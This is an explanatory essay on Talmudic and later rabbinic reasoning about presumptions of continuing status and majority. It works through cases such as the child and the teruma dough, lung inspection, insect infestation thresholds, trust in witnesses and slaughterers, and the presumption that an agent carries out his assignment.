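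Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests more simply that Rabbi Yochanan would not burn the dough in case Rabbi Meir was right. This also explains the case of the creeping animals, because according to the Tosafot even Rabbi Meir accepts a majority that one can count. It explains the miscarriage case too if the majority there is overwhelming.

### Physical facts before legal labels

Earlier statuses also differ in strength. In the skin disease case, the Tosafot thought that Rabbi Yehoshua ranked the man's physical status above his legal one. Rabbi Yehoshua's whole ruling was the word "dull". In the text printed by the Steinsaltz Center, Rabba, a Babylonian rabbi, explained that the man is pure, as if his patch were too dull to count.

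Shkop's distinction between settling the source of a doubt and settling only what to do about it explains the ranking. The source of this doubt is whether the white patch or the white hair appeared first. If we presume that the man's skin stayed clear for as long as possible, the patch came after the hair, and he is pure. If we presume instead that he stayed impure, we still don't know the order. His legal status depends on that order, so once the presumption about his body settles it, the other presumption isn't needed.

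Koppel gives a related reason. He thinks most presumptions of continuing status are only rules of conduct, but that the presumption about the body rests on a view of the world in which facts last unless something contradicts them.

The pool is an obvious difficulty for the ranking, since it had physically been full and the Sages still ruled by the man's earlier impurity. One possible answer is that the later shortage had weakened the presumption about the pool. But in the skin case, the patch is just as visible as the shortage, and Rabbi Yehoshua did not let it weaken the presumption about the man's body. Most of the rabbis declared that man impure, so the ranking explains only a minority opinion in his case.

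### Is a majority simply better evidence?

A natural reason to rank majority above an earlier status is that a majority is evidence. Knowing what most children do helps us guess what this child did, but the dough's purity an hour ago does not. Avraham similarly treats a majority of judges as a way to find the right answer, unlike a democratic majority, which determines what the public wants.

If this were the whole reason, a majority should override an earlier status in every area of law, and equal odds should lead to equal rulings. The first prediction fails in monetary law. The Talmudic rabbi Shmuel held that courts do not follow the majority there, and Yeshivat Har Etzion cites the Tosafot's proof that he meant only cases where the defendant has possession. In that proof, a young pigeon found more than fifty cubits from a dovecote belongs to the finder, because the law follows the majority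 of pigeons in the world and nobody had possession of the bird before. If possession is no more evidence than the dough's earlier purity, as Avraham holds, it is unclear why a majority overrides the dough's purity but not possession.

The rule of following the majority has an exception. Suppose nine of ten butchers' shops are kosher. Meat found in the street takes the status of most shops, so it is permitted. But if someone buys meat in one of the ten shops and forgets which, it is forbidden, because the rabbis treat a doubt about things fixed in their places as half and half.

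Sometimes an earlier status prevails even when it has probably changed. Resh Lakish permits using a broken idol, on the assumption that its owner has renounced it. Rabbi Yochanan forbids it because it was certainly an idol and was only possibly renounced, though the Tosafot observe that the owner probably did renounce it.

### Counting and judging

Koppel explains these results by separating counted majorities from projected ones. A counted majority works like a calculation about dice, in which one lists the possibilities and adds them up. He treats it as a rule about sets that applies equally whether the majority is 51 percent or 99. Meat in the street has left the shops and needs its own status, so it takes the status of most shops. Meat bought inside a shop still belongs to a mixed set and takes a mixed status. He illustrates the difference with a box of nine white balls and one black.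 Once someone draws a ball and hides it, "it is white" is either true or false, but before the draw there is no particular ball for that statement to describe.

A projected majority is more like an insurer's estimate of how long a man of forty will live. Someone has to decide which group he belongs to and whether past experience of that group is a good enough guide. Koppel concludes that a projected majority counts only when the rabbis have approved it, and that they could give it any of the three strengths he describes. They treated some projected majorities as certain, even as a basis for a death sentence in cases of presumed kinship, and others only as defaults.

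In the 2017 version of Koppel's account, as in the earlier one, Rabbi Meir puts most projected majorities in this weakest group. The presumption of continuing status is also a default, so the two cancel and produce Rabbi Meir's tie without any arithmetic. The account also implies that he would follow a counted majority, as the Tosafot say he does. Koppel adopts Rabbi Osher Weiss's suggestion that no recognised generalisation covers the case of the broken idol, so the likelihood there is only a hunch.

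Koppel's account is less helpful in predicting which generalisations the rabbis will accept. Maimonides rules that a child standing beside a cemetery with roses in his hand is pure, even if roses grow there only in an impure spot, because someone else may have picked them for him. One could just as well generalise that children pick flowers themselves, and rule him impure. The rabbis judge how strong a projected majority is, so often the only way to learn its strength is to look at their ruling.

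The majority in the dough case also falls between Koppel's grades. As Rabbi Yochanan understood the Sages, the majority of children overrides the dough's earlier purity, so this majority is stronger than a default. But it does not justify burning teruma, so it is weaker than the counted majority of creeping animals, which belongs to Koppel's middle grade. Koppel could call it a default and say that some other rule resolves the tie strictly, much as Rabbenu Tam does. But that would contradict the Talmud, which says that the majority itself prevails over the earlier status.

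### Decisions that stick

Gabbay and Koppel go further and argue that these rules determine what people should do without estimating probabilities. Once a rule has settled a question, the decision stands, even if later events make it look odd.

Milk from a cow with a fatal defect is forbidden, but one may drink the milk of any particular cow because most cows are healthy. If forbidden milk falls into permitted milk, the mixture is allowed only when there is more than sixty times as much permitted milk. Suppose 5 percent of cows have hidden defects and a dairy pools the milk of a thousand cows that give equal amounts. About fifty of them are probably defective, and the rule for mixtures would allow at most sixteen. Most authorities nevertheless permit the milk, because each cow already counts as healthy and so the tank legally contains no forbidden milk. If they ruled by an estimate of what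 is actually in the tank, they would have to forbid it.

On Rashi's reading of the child and the dough, this model favours Resh Lakish. One first follows the majority and decides that the child is impure. The child certainly touched the dough, so if that decision stands, the dough is impure and the priests should burn it. Rabbi Yochanan, whom Maimonides follows, lets the original doubt about the child count again when the priests decide whether to burn the dough. On Rabbenu Tam's reading, the conflict disappears because the child's impurity was never in doubt, so there is no earlier decision to preserve.

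## When must one check before relying on a presumption?

People who buy pooled milk cannot examine the thousand cows it came from. But people could often settle a doubt just by looking or asking someone, and it is less clear why they may rely on a presumption in those cases.

The Talmud discusses this problem in connection with Passover, when Jews may not own or eat leavened food. On the night before the eve of the festival, each householder searches his home for leaven by lamplight. Suppose a man rents a house the next morning and does not know whether the owner searched it. In the text on Sefaria, someone asks Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, whether the tenant may presume that the owner did. The first response is "Let him ask the owner of the house," which would leave the question with no practical use. But the owner is away, so the ruling decides whether the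 tenant must take the trouble to search.

Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak cites a baraita that accepts anyone's word that leaven has been removed, even that of a woman, a slave or a child, whose testimony courts did not normally admit. He infers that the baraita must actually rely on a presumption that everyone searches on time. In the continuation on Sefaria, someone objects that the baraita should then have mentioned the presumption and not the witnesses. The reply is that the baraita may concern a house that the owner is known not to have searched, but that his household say they searched themselves. They may be believed because only rabbinic law requires the search, while under Torah law it is enough to renounce the leaven.

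This answer makes the presumption possible but does not prove it, and Daf Digest calls the proof inconclusive. Maimonides still ruled that the tenant may assume the owner searched, according to OU Torah's *1,103. Searching a Rented House*.

Later authorities read the remark about asking the owner as a duty to ask. Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of the Chabad Hasidic movement, writes in *Section 437* of his code that the tenant must ask if the owner, his wife or anyone in his household is in town. If none of them is, the tenant may rely on the presumption, and he renounces any leaven that remains.

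The Talmud's remark is weak support for this duty, since it may mean only that a sensible tenant would ask. Shneur Zalman gives a better reason. He argues that the house certainly contained leaven all year, and that if the tenant can find out whether it still does, he should not override that earlier status with a presumption about how people behave. This reason would not oblige the cook in the first example to check her lentils, because she presumes only that they stayed as they were.

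The duty is also light. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Pesachim*, the Tosafot suggest that if a member of the household reports that the owner searched, the tenant need not also ask the owner. A tenant who rented the house on the condition that the owner had searched it cannot cancel the lease if he finds that the owner had not. Abaye explains that people are glad to perform a commandment, even at their own expense.

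### Majority where one could look

The same problem arises for majorities in tractate Chullin, where ten rabbis offer biblical proofs that one may rely on a projected majority. Most cite a law under which nobody seems able to examine an animal for a fatal defect. Mar son of Ravina, for example, cites the Passover lamb, whose bones nobody may break. The membrane around its brain might be perforated, yet the Torah requires people to eat the lamb. The reply in Sefaria's text is that one could burn through the skull with a hot coal and look inside, since burning a bone does not count as breaking it.

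Rav Kahana cites the execution of murderers. The victim might already have had a fatal defect, in which case his killer would not deserve death. The rabbis consider examining the corpse for one. This would mutilate it, but they suppose a court would do so to save the killer's life. Even then, the weapon might have gone in where there was already a hole. Rav Ashi makes the same point about slaughter, where the knife may cut through an earlier perforation and destroy the evidence.

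A colleague told Rav Ashi that his proof covers only cases where checking is impossible, and that perhaps one must check when it is possible. He pointed to Rabbi Meir, who takes minorities into account. Even Rabbi Meir must have eaten the Passover lamb, because the Torah commands it, so he must have relied on the majority where he could not check. On Sefaria, the passage ends with the concession that the Sages' rule may have the same limit.

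Rashi did not accept this limit as law. According to The Jewish Press, he held that one may follow a projected majority even though the rabbis of the Talmud found no source for doing so. Greene (2026) writes that Rashi suggests either that the rule is a tradition from Sinai or that a projected majority is a kind of counted majority. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the passage, where the rabbis look for a source because they think the verse for counted majorities does not cover projected ones.

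### Why the lungs but not the other organs?

In practice, butchers follow the majority for almost every organ. Maimonides, in *Mishneh Torah · Ritual Slaughter · Chapter 11*, requires an inspection only when there is reason to suspect a problem, and only for that problem. If an animal fell, one looks for crushed organs. If a bird's wing is out of joint, one looks for a hole in its lung.

The lungs of cattle and other mammals are the exception. Karo's *Shulchan Arukh*, on Sefaria, requires checking them every time for adhesions, strands of tissue that may indicate a perforation. Karo adds that a snake should bite anyone who eats the meat without checking.

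Klass (2026), in *Aiding or Abetting?*, collects the reasons commentators gave for requiring a check of the lungs. Rashi thought lung defects were common enough for the rabbis to refuse to rely on the majority. Rashba mentioned that these defects are easy to see, so someone would probably notice one after customers had cooked the meat. Not all of those customers would then throw it away. He also compared skipping the check to shutting one's eyes to a prohibition. Joseph Teomim, in his eighteenth-century commentary *Pri Megadim*, added that lungs are much easier to check than other organs.

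The rules on inspecting birds suggest that the frequency of defects matters most. Maimonides had never heard of anyone inspecting a bird's lungs without a specific reason. Some authorities now require routine lung inspection for chickens, because modern farming has made lung problems common.

### Fringes that were sound yesterday

The Torah requires fringes (*tzitzit*) on the corners of a four-cornered garment. Before putting the garment on and saying the blessing, a man checks that the strings are intact, even though they were intact yesterday. The Rosh thought this unnecessary, since the fringes keep their earlier status. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Simanim 8:1-8:13 The Wearing of Tzitzit* explains why most authorities disagree with him.

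Abraham Gombiner, in his seventeenth-century commentary *Magen Avraham*, gave two reasons for checking the strings: people may rely on an earlier status only when they cannot check, and strings can break at any time, so their earlier status is unreliable. His contemporary David HaLevi Segal, known as the Taz, thought the earlier status would normally be enough, but that one should take extra care to avoid saying a blessing in vain.

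These reasons lead to different rules. On Segal's view, a man who wears two fringed garments needs to check only one, since one valid set justifies the blessing. On Gombiner's first view, which apparently treats lack of time as a kind of impossibility, a man in a hurry may skip the check. The *Mishnah Berurah*, an influential modern commentary, requires checking the second garment but lets a man in a hurry skip the check. OU Kosher's *Checking Tzitzis Strings* notes that other authorities, including Ovadia Yosef, regard the whole check as exemplary conduct, not an obligation. All agree that a man who is late should skip it to pray with the community.

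In Gombiner's first reason, "possible" must mean something like "easy", as with asking a landlord who is in town. If it meant only that someone could check, a butcher would have to open every organ, which Karo does not require. Gombiner's second, more specific reason is that fringes fray with use, much as water trickles out of a pool, so yesterday's inspection is a weaker basis for today's presumption.

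### How common is a common minority?

Nahmanides turned the practice with lungs into a general rule. He required a check whenever a problem affects a *mi'ut ha-matzui*, a "common minority" of cases, as Din Online's *Examining Food for Insects* (2024) explains. Rashba applied this to insects, which the Torah forbids as food. One may eat a vegetable that rarely contains insects without inspecting it, but must inspect one that contains them fairly often, even though most samples are clean.

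Isaac ben Sheshet, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi known as the Rivash, described a common minority as close to half. Hoffman, in an article on infested quinoa, reports two readings. Under the usual one, a minority is common only if it is almost 50 percent, which Hoffman finds odd because nearly every minority would then be uncommon. Under the other, any minority over 25 percent is close enough to half to count as common.

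Jacob of Karlin, in his nineteenth-century responsa *Mishkenot Yaakov*, set the threshold at 10 percent. He combined two Talmudic passages about wine. In one, the owner of wine set aside for teruma, as in the case of the barrel that turned to vinegar, must check it three times a year. In the other, a buyer must accept a batch of wine in which 10 percent has gone bad. Critics object that bad wine is not the same as vinegar. Shmuel Wosner, a twentieth-century Israeli authority, added that the passages do not show that a rate below 10 percent is uncommon.

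The rule began with lungs, so they are one way to test these figures. Din Online estimates that about 20 percent of cattle today are definitely treifot, which is twice Jacob's threshold but below the Rivash's on either reading. The Rivash's figure could still be right if cattle were less healthy in his time, or if he also counted doubtful lungs.

Other authorities doubt that a percentage is the right test. Hoffman applies their views to quinoa, after an expert told him that 20 to 30 percent of what he had examined was infested:

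| Authority | When a minority requires a check | Check the quinoa? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivash, usual reading | It is almost half | No |
| Rivash, other reading | It is more than a quarter | Perhaps |
| *Mishkenot Yaakov* | It is at least 10% | Yes |
| *Beit Ephraim* | It is certainly present somewhere in the batch | No |
| Wosner | It always accompanies the majority, even below 10% | No |
| Falk | People would not be surprised to find it | Yes |
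| Elyashiv | It is at least about 4–7% (reports differ) | Yes |

Hoffman concludes that people should generally check the quinoa before eating it. OU Kosher, which publishes a guide to checking produce, uses the 10 percent threshold.

Whether a percentage threshold is met also depends on the unit one counts. Suppose one lettuce leaf in a hundred has an insect on it and a head has twenty leaves. If each leaf's chance is independent of the others, the chance of at least one insect in a head is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. For a crate of twelve heads, it is about 91 percent. Jacob's threshold would therefore require a check if one counts heads but not if one counts leaves, and even the Rivash's would require one if one counts crates. Real insects cluster, which lowers the figures for heads and crates, but the choice of unit can still matter more than the choice of threshold. Yosef Shalom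 Elyashiv, a leading Israeli authority, ruled that a shopper should count the unit people usually buy, and a diner the portion he is eating.

A food's infestation rate can also change. Moshe Feinstein wrote that Americans could presume their cabbage free of insects, because farmers sprayed it. Moshe Vaye, who wrote a standard modern guide to the subject, thinks this was true in Feinstein's lifetime but that cabbage is infested again now that farmers use less pesticide. A single dish can also lose the presumption. If a cook finds three insects in it, nobody may eat it until someone has inspected all of it.

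### Torah law, rabbinic law or custom?

Maimonides considered the routine lung check a custom, because he read the Talmud as requiring an inspection only when there is reason for suspicion. Nahmanides and Rashba argued that the Talmudic rabbis had already made it an obligation. Shabbatai HaKohen, the seventeenth-century commentator called the Shach, likewise treated the duty to check for a common minority as rabbinic. Hoffman takes this to be the accepted view, but notes that the duty seems to be biblical according to another commentary, the *Pri To'ar*.

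The rabbinic view follows easily from Rashi's position. If the Torah lets people follow a majority, they may rely on 80 healthy animals in 100, and only a later decree could require them to check. The biblical view would fit the doubt that the rabbis in Chullin left unresolved, since none of their ten proofs covers a case in which someone could check.

In a story Klass tells, an animal owner offered a slaughterer work but said he would eat the meat even if it turned out to be treifa. Tzvi Pesach Frank, a chief rabbi of Jerusalem, advised the slaughterer not to check the lungs. People who ate unchecked meat would break only a rabbinic rule, since most animals have no disqualifying defect and Torah law allows relying on that majority. If he checked and found one, they would knowingly eat meat that the Torah forbids.

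Eliezer Waldenberg rejected this advice in his responsa *Tzitz Eliezer*. He argued that one may commit a small sin to save others from a greater one only if they would otherwise certainly commit it, which isn't certain here because any given animal is probably healthy. Besides, the customers would still be sinning by eating unchecked meat. Frank's advice is uncomfortable because it uses the presumption to keep people from learning something they would ignore.

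### When the evidence is gone

Sometimes checking is no longer possible. Maimonides describes a dog that runs off with an animal's lung before anyone has inspected it. He permits the meat because one does not presume a prohibition without evidence. He adds that the custom of checking does not cover lost lungs, since customs do not develop around rare events. If someone has removed the lung but it still exists, one must inflate it to see whether it leaks.

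Maimonides permitted an animal's meat if the lung was lost before it was checked, and Karo follows him. Maimonides's critic Abraham ben David of Posquières (the Ra'avad) forbade the meat because lung defects are common. Isserles allows people to rely on Maimonides only to avoid a severe financial loss.

Nahmanides ruled that if an unchecked lung was lost by accident, the meat is permitted, but if someone threw it away deliberately, the meat is forbidden. The animal is equally likely to have been healthy in either case, so the rule protects the duty to check. Without it, a butcher could escape that duty by throwing the lung away.

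The leniency for lost lungs does not show that the duty to check is only rabbinic, because the Torah could require people to check whenever they can and still let them follow the majority when they can't, as Rav Ashi's colleague suggested. But that leniency applies only when there is a majority to follow. Din Online reports that untreated broccoli always contains insects, so people may not eat it if nobody can inspect it properly.

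## Whose word and whose work may be relied on?

Most people who eat meat have never seen the animal's lungs. They rely on a slaughterer who says he checked them, so they need some reason to trust him.

The presumption of fitness is explained in two ways, that people keep the innocence they started with and that ordinary people are probably decent. These explanations can lead to different results for a stranger in a town where many people are lax. Under the first, he should still count as fit because he started life as innocent as anyone, but under the second, his neighbours' conduct is a reason to doubt him.

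Maimonides' rules about food, in Sefaria's *Who and How to Trust?*, give some support to each explanation. When Jews ruled the Land of Israel, people there bought wine from any Jew, while buyers abroad needed a seller with a reputation for keeping the dietary laws. By Maimonides' time, buyers everywhere needed such a seller, for meat and cheese as well as wine. A standard that varies with place and period looks like an estimate of how people behave. But a guest may eat his host's meat and drink his wine in any place and period, even if he knows only that the host is a Jew. Perhaps this is because a merchant can profit from selling forbidden wine as permitted, whereas a host would usually drink it himself.

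Known offences end this trust. Nobody may stay with a host who has a reputation for being lax, and a visitor who does so anyway may not eat the host's meat or drink his wine until a fit person vouches for them. The host's word is no longer enough, even if the wine is in fact good.

The case is harder when two witnesses contradict two others. At least one pair must be wrong, and nobody knows which. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *trei u trei* explains that each pair, considered separately, can still be presumed fit, because nobody has testified against the witnesses themselves. This is hard to defend as an estimate, since at least half of the witnesses have testified falsely. It makes better sense as a continuing status, because each witness was fit before and nobody has shown that any particular one has changed. The same essay holds that the presumption does not help a man whom two witnesses call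 fit and two call unfit. This is stricter than the view that contradictory testimony cancels out and leaves the earlier status in force.

### When one person's word is enough

One witness is enough for ritual questions because they do not require formal testimony, as Yeshiva.co's *Reliability Regarding Kashrut* explains. Disputes about money, punishments and family status do require it, and the witnesses in those cases must not have a direct interest in the matter.

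The rabbis apply this to the slaughterer's knife. In Hadran's text of Chullin, Rav Yosef declared thirteen animals forbidden because a nick was found in the knife after the last one was slaughtered. Rav Kahana required the knife to be examined between animals. Someone objects that a scholar should then have to do each examination, since slaughterers showed their knives to a scholar before they began. The rabbis answer that the slaughterer's word is enough, and Rabbi Yochanan had explained that slaughterers show the knife only out of respect for the scholar.

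One person's word carries less weight when it contradicts an earlier status. Taragin explains in *The Reliability of One Eid in Situations of Be-Yado* that the Talmud trusts a single witness only when nobody knows of an earlier status or when the witness confirms it. In the Talmud's example, one person may say whether a piece of fat is the permitted or the forbidden kind when it could be either. But if a woman is known to be married, one person's word that her husband has divorced her does not free her to marry someone else.

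A living animal is also known to be forbidden, but people believe the slaughterer who says he slaughtered it properly. The usual explanation is that he had the power to make the animal permitted himself, a power the rabbis call *be-yado*, "in his hand". A witness, by contrast, has no power to divorce another man's wife.

A person's silence can add weight to the word of a single witness. In the tractate that reports the dispute at Yavneh, Abaye considers a witness who tells a man he owes a sacrifice for a sin, or that his pure food has become impure. According to Hadran's summary, Abaye holds that people accept this testimony if the man says nothing. The man would presumably have objected if he knew it was false.

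### Families, priests and children

The Mishnah seems to require a man who marries a woman from a priestly family to check eight of her female ancestors, and more if her family is not priestly. In Sefaria's text, Rav Yehuda quotes his teacher Rav as saying that this is only Rabbi Meir's opinion, and that the Sages presume that all families are fit. Rav Chama bar Gurya says in Rav's name that the Mishnah applies only when someone has objected to the family.

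The rabbis first treat these as conflicting reports of what Rav taught. My Jewish Learning's *Kiddushin 76* describes another version of the discussion, which combines them. In this version, the Sages presume that families are fit, but everyone agrees that after an objection, one must investigate a family before marrying into it. The objection does not prove that anything is wrong with the family.

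The presumption also varied by place. According to *Kiddushin 71a-b* (2016), people accepted Babylonian families unless someone proved a flaw in their lineage, judged families in the Land of Israel by what they knew of each one, and expected proof from families elsewhere. Ze'iri, a Babylonian who had come to study with Rabbi Yochanan, kept avoiding marriage to Rabbi Yochanan's daughter. Rabbi Yochanan asked him whether the local Torah was fit but the local daughters were not.

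A priest must descend from Aaron through his father's line. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *69b* explains that mistakes are serious because a sacrifice offered by a non-priest does not atone for the nation, and a hidden flaw in one family's lineage can spread to other priestly families by marriage. Even so, people accepted a man as a priest because he acted as one. In Babylonia, regularly giving the priestly blessing was enough, while in the Land of Israel he also had to receive teruma at the threshing floor.

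The sons of Barzilai, a family that returned from the Babylonian exile, could not find their records. The governor barred them from the "most holy" food until a priest could consult the oracle, the Urim and Thummim. Rabbi Yose inferred that they could go on eating lesser sacred food, as they had in exile, and took this as proof that a presumption is powerful. The rabbis disagree about whether he meant all teruma or only the kind required by rabbinic law, the only kind the family had eaten abroad.

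Later authorities argued about how far to trust the presumption that a man is a priest after centuries without records. In the sixteenth century, Samuel de Medina let a priest marry a woman who had been a captive as a young girl, though priests may not marry a woman whom her captors raped. He reasoned that she might not have been raped and that the man might not be a priest. Ezekiel Katzenellenbogen, a later rabbi, angrily rejected the idea that modern priests are doubtful. If they were, one could also question the rule against their marrying divorced women, which all authorities still apply.

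Conduct can also establish who someone's parents are. In a Mishnah discussed in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *daf 79b continued*, a man and his wife, both of known lineage, go abroad, and he comes back with children nobody recognises. He need not prove that the children are hers if she is with him, but he must if she has died. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains that people presume a woman is the mother of children who behave towards her as children do towards a mother. If she died abroad, nobody at home has seen how the children behaved towards her.

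Courts relied on this presumption even for the death penalty. Bar Kappara told of a woman who came to Jerusalem carrying a boy on her shoulders. She raised him, and when he grew up he had sex with her. The court had them both stoned for incest, "not because he was definitely her son, but because he was 'tied to her'". Rabba bar Rav Huna applied the same rule to a man and woman who raise a boy and a girl in their home.

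In the next lines of the Talmud, Rabbi Yochanan refuses to burn the priests' dough because of a presumption about what children touch. Yeshivat Har Etzion asks whether he would execute people on a presumption but not burn dough on one. The two presumptions differ greatly in strength, because neighbours had watched the boy and the woman for years, while the ruling about the dough depends on what most children do. Courts could also almost never punish incest if they required direct proof of descent, since nobody can testify to having seen a man become a father. But the woman might have taken in an orphan, and the court admitted it did not know whether she had.

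### Does an agent do what he was sent to do?

Trusting someone's work can mean trusting that he did it at all. On the Sabbath, a person may walk only two thousand cubits, about a kilometre, beyond the place where he is staying. If he sets up an *eruv* by leaving food at a spot within that distance before the Sabbath begins, the spot becomes his base, and he may walk two thousand cubits from there.

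All Daf's *The Chazakah That a Shali'ach Fulfils His Mission* summarises a baraita about a man who sends the food for an eruv by elephant or monkey and tells someone to take it from the animal and put it in place. The baraita rules that the eruv is valid. Rav Chisda explains that the sender watched the animal arrive. The other man might still have ignored his instructions, but Rav Yechiel answers that an agent is presumed to carry out his assignment.

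Rav Nachman limited this presumption to rabbinic law, while Rav Sheshet applied it to Torah law too. OU Torah's *Siman* gives Rashi's reason for the limit. He reasoned that if the agent has in fact done nothing, only a rabbinic law is broken, which is less serious. This reason concerns how serious a mistake would be, so it holds even if agents are no more diligent about rabbinic law than about Torah law.

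In Hadran's *Eruvin 32*, Rav Sheshet offers three proofs. One is based on the *omer*, an offering that the priests bring on the second day of Passover. Nobody may eat grain from the new crop until they bring it, but people far from Jerusalem may start at midday without hearing that they have. Rav Nachman replies that the reason is in the Mishnah itself, where it says that the court is not lazy about the offering. Some reported that Rav Nachman used this text as his own proof, because it suggests that an ordinary agent might be lazy. Rav Sheshet could answer that an ordinary agent is only slower and finishes by the end of the day.

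The second proof is about a woman who owes sacrifices after childbirth. She puts money in a collection box at the Temple, immerses, and eats sacrificial food that evening, trusting that the priests have brought her offerings. Rav Nachman replies that the priests' court never leaves until it has spent all the money in the box.

Rav Sheshet's third proof concerns an owner who tells someone to fill a basket with figs from his tree. The owner knows the size of the basket, so he could have set aside tithes for it from other produce. If he is a *chaver*, someone known to be careful about tithes, Rabbi Judah the Prince lets people eat the figs without tithing them. His father, Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, does not, because the priests' share should be taken from produce that lies next to the rest, and a *chaver* would not break that rule. Rav Sheshet argues that, apart from this concern, both trust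 the owner to have tithed, as one trusts an agent. Rav Nachman replies that they relied on a narrower presumption, that a *chaver* never lets untithed produce leave his hands.

Rav Nachman's replies show that the people in these cases were more reliable than most, so the proofs establish nothing about ordinary agents. The case of the figs also shows that we may learn little about what someone did from knowing he has a good character. Rabbi Judah thought a careful man would commit a small offence to keep an ignorant neighbour from committing a greater one, but his father disagreed.

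### Slaughter and teruma

In Chullin, Rav Nachman rules that someone who sends an agent to slaughter a chicken and later finds it slaughtered may presume it was done properly. But if he sends an agent to separate teruma and later finds that someone has separated it, he may not presume that the teruma is valid. In Sefaria's text, Rav Dimi bar Yosef objects to the difference, since agents either do their jobs or they don't. Rav Nachman jokes that Rav Dimi will understand once he has eaten a huge measure of salt over it.

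He explains that one cannot presume in either case that the agent did the job, because somebody else may have overheard the instructions and acted on them. If a stranger slaughtered the chicken, it is still permitted, since most people who slaughter know how, but teruma separated by a stranger is invalid, because only the owner or someone he appointed may separate it. Dafyomi.co.il's *Performing an Act on Behalf of Another Person Without His Consent* traces the rule about teruma to the words "you also" in Numbers 18:28, from which the rabbis learned that an agent must act with the owner's knowledge and consent.

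One cannot presume that a slaughterer known to be ignorant is competent. Rav ruled that an onlooker may eat the meat only if he watched the slaughter from beginning to end. Seeing the man cut either the windpipe or the gullet correctly is not enough, because he may have been lucky and then botched the other cut.

Where the meat is found can also matter. Someone who loses his goats and finds them slaughtered may eat them if they are in a house, but not if they are on a rubbish heap in the market, because someone has probably thrown them away as unfit. Two rabbis disagreed about whether people throw carcasses on a rubbish heap inside a house, and so about whether the owner may eat goats found there.

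### The agent who died

In Hadran's *Nazir 12*, a man tells an agent to betroth a woman for him but does not say which one. The agent dies before reporting back. Rabbi Yochanan ruled that the man may not marry any woman, because one presumes that the agent found him a wife, and any other woman might be that wife's mother, daughter or sister, whom he may not marry.

Resh Lakish objected with a case in which someone sets aside one bird as a burnt offering and another as a sin offering, and one of them flies away. Other people may still offer birds of their own, though any bird they buy could be the one that escaped. Rabbi Yochanan answered that birds move about, so one follows the majority of birds. A woman has a home, even if the agent met her in the market, so the doubt about her counts as half and half, like the doubt about meat from a forgotten shop.

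Rava added that Rabbi Yochanan would let the man marry a woman with no such relatives. He would allow this even if she had a sister who was married when the man sent the agent and was divorced soon afterwards. People appoint agents only for what they could do themselves at the time, and the man could not have betrothed a married woman. Someone suggested that he may have meant to include any woman who became free later, as a person can vow to pay for the offerings of someone who has not yet become a nazirite. The rabbis answered that a vow can cover future cases but an agent's appointment does not.

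Maimonides includes Rabbi Yochanan's ruling in his code, as OU Torah's *1,507. An Agent Who Dies* notes. The ruling makes little sense as an estimate of risk. Suppose the agent was equally likely to choose any of 10,000 unmarried women, and the man now wants to marry someone with three unmarried close relatives. The chance that the agent chose one of those relatives is 3 in 10,000.

The Tosafot asked why other men may marry, when any of them might be marrying the woman the agent betrothed. According to Ohr Somayach's *Nazir 9*, they answered that other men may rely on the majority of women, whom the agent did not betroth. The sender could have done so too, but the rabbis penalised him for not naming anyone. The penalty explains why only he is barred from marrying, whereas Rabbi Yochanan's reply about women's homes, taken literally, would seem to bar every man.

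### Strict or lenient?

Hadran's *Gittin 64* returns to the ruling about the dead agent. A husband says he gave an agent a bill of divorce to deliver, and the agent agrees. The wife says she received it and lost it. Rabbi Yochanan ruled that she may not remarry without two witnesses.

The rabbis consider whether to believe the agent, the husband or the wife. The agent no longer has the document, and his word might have carried more weight if he did. The husband says only that he handed it over, not that he divorced her. The rabbis also cannot rely on Rav Hamnuna's presumption that a wife would not dare to lie to her husband's face about a divorce, because the husband and the agent have already confirmed part of her story, and that might make her bold enough to invent the rest.

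Finally, someone suggests relying on the presumption that an agent carries out his assignment, as in the case of the man who may not marry. The rabbis answer that this presumption applies only when it leads to a stricter result.

| Assignment | Presume that the agent did it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the eruv in place | Yes | The sender may walk farther |
| Betroth an unnamed woman | Yes | The sender may not marry |
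| Deliver a bill of divorce | No | The wife may not remarry |
| Slaughter a chicken | No, according to Rav Nachman | The meat is permitted anyway |
| Separate teruma | No, according to Rav Nachman | The teruma is not presumed valid |

Rabbenu Tam used the passages about divorce and slaughter to support Rav Nachman. On his view, one may presume that an agent did his task in rabbinic matters, such as the eruv, even when this leads to a more lenient ruling, but under Torah law only when it leads to a stricter one. This fits every row of the table. It also suggests that we can learn little from the presumption about how reliable agents are, since an agent's diligence does not depend on whether his success would make the law stricter.

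According to All Daf, the Rosh preferred Rav Sheshet's view because the geonim had a rule that the law follows him in ritual matters. The Rosh argued that Rav Sheshet trusted an agent only when the agent knows the sender will rely on him and might sin if the agent fails. A man who promises to place an eruv knows that if he forgets, his friend will walk too far. An agent who has not slaughtered a chicken has no such worry, because the owner will find it alive. Likewise, an owner who sees no teruma beside his produce will know that nobody has separated it.

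This better explains why people can trust an agent, since it gives him a motive to do the job. It explains the teruma less convincingly, because in Rav Nachman's case the owner found teruma already separated. The leading Tosafist Isaac of Dampierre answered that the agent does not consider that someone else might overhear and do it. The case of the unnamed woman also needs a separate explanation, such as the penalty the Tosafot suggested, because an agent who betroths nobody does not cause anyone to sin.

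Later authorities added conditions. The *Mishnah Berurah* trusts an agent to place an eruv only if he explicitly agreed to do it. *Magen Avraham* holds that if an agent is known to have done the job, one may assume that he followed his instructions. *Mishneh LaMelekh* thinks the presumption does not apply when an owner sends an agent to sell part of an animal to a non-Jew (so that its firstborn will not be sacred), because the agent may try hard and still not find a buyer.

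*Mishneh LaMelekh* also explains why people need the presumption in rabbinic law, where one resolves doubts leniently anyway. People may not deliberately create a doubt and then rely on the lenient rule, so they need the presumption to send an agent in the first place.

### When the sender changes his mind

An agent might also follow his instructions exactly after the sender has changed his mind. A husband who has sent his wife a bill of divorce can cancel it until she receives it. In Posen Library's *Mishnah Gittin*, he can do this by telling the agent or his wife himself, or by sending a messenger to either of them.

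Husbands could once also assemble a court wherever they were and cancel the divorce document there. Bankier, in *Annulling a Get*, cites Bartenura's explanation that this was dangerous because the agent and the wife might not know. The agent would then deliver a worthless document, and the wife would think she was divorced. Rabban Gamliel the Elder banned the practice in the first century.

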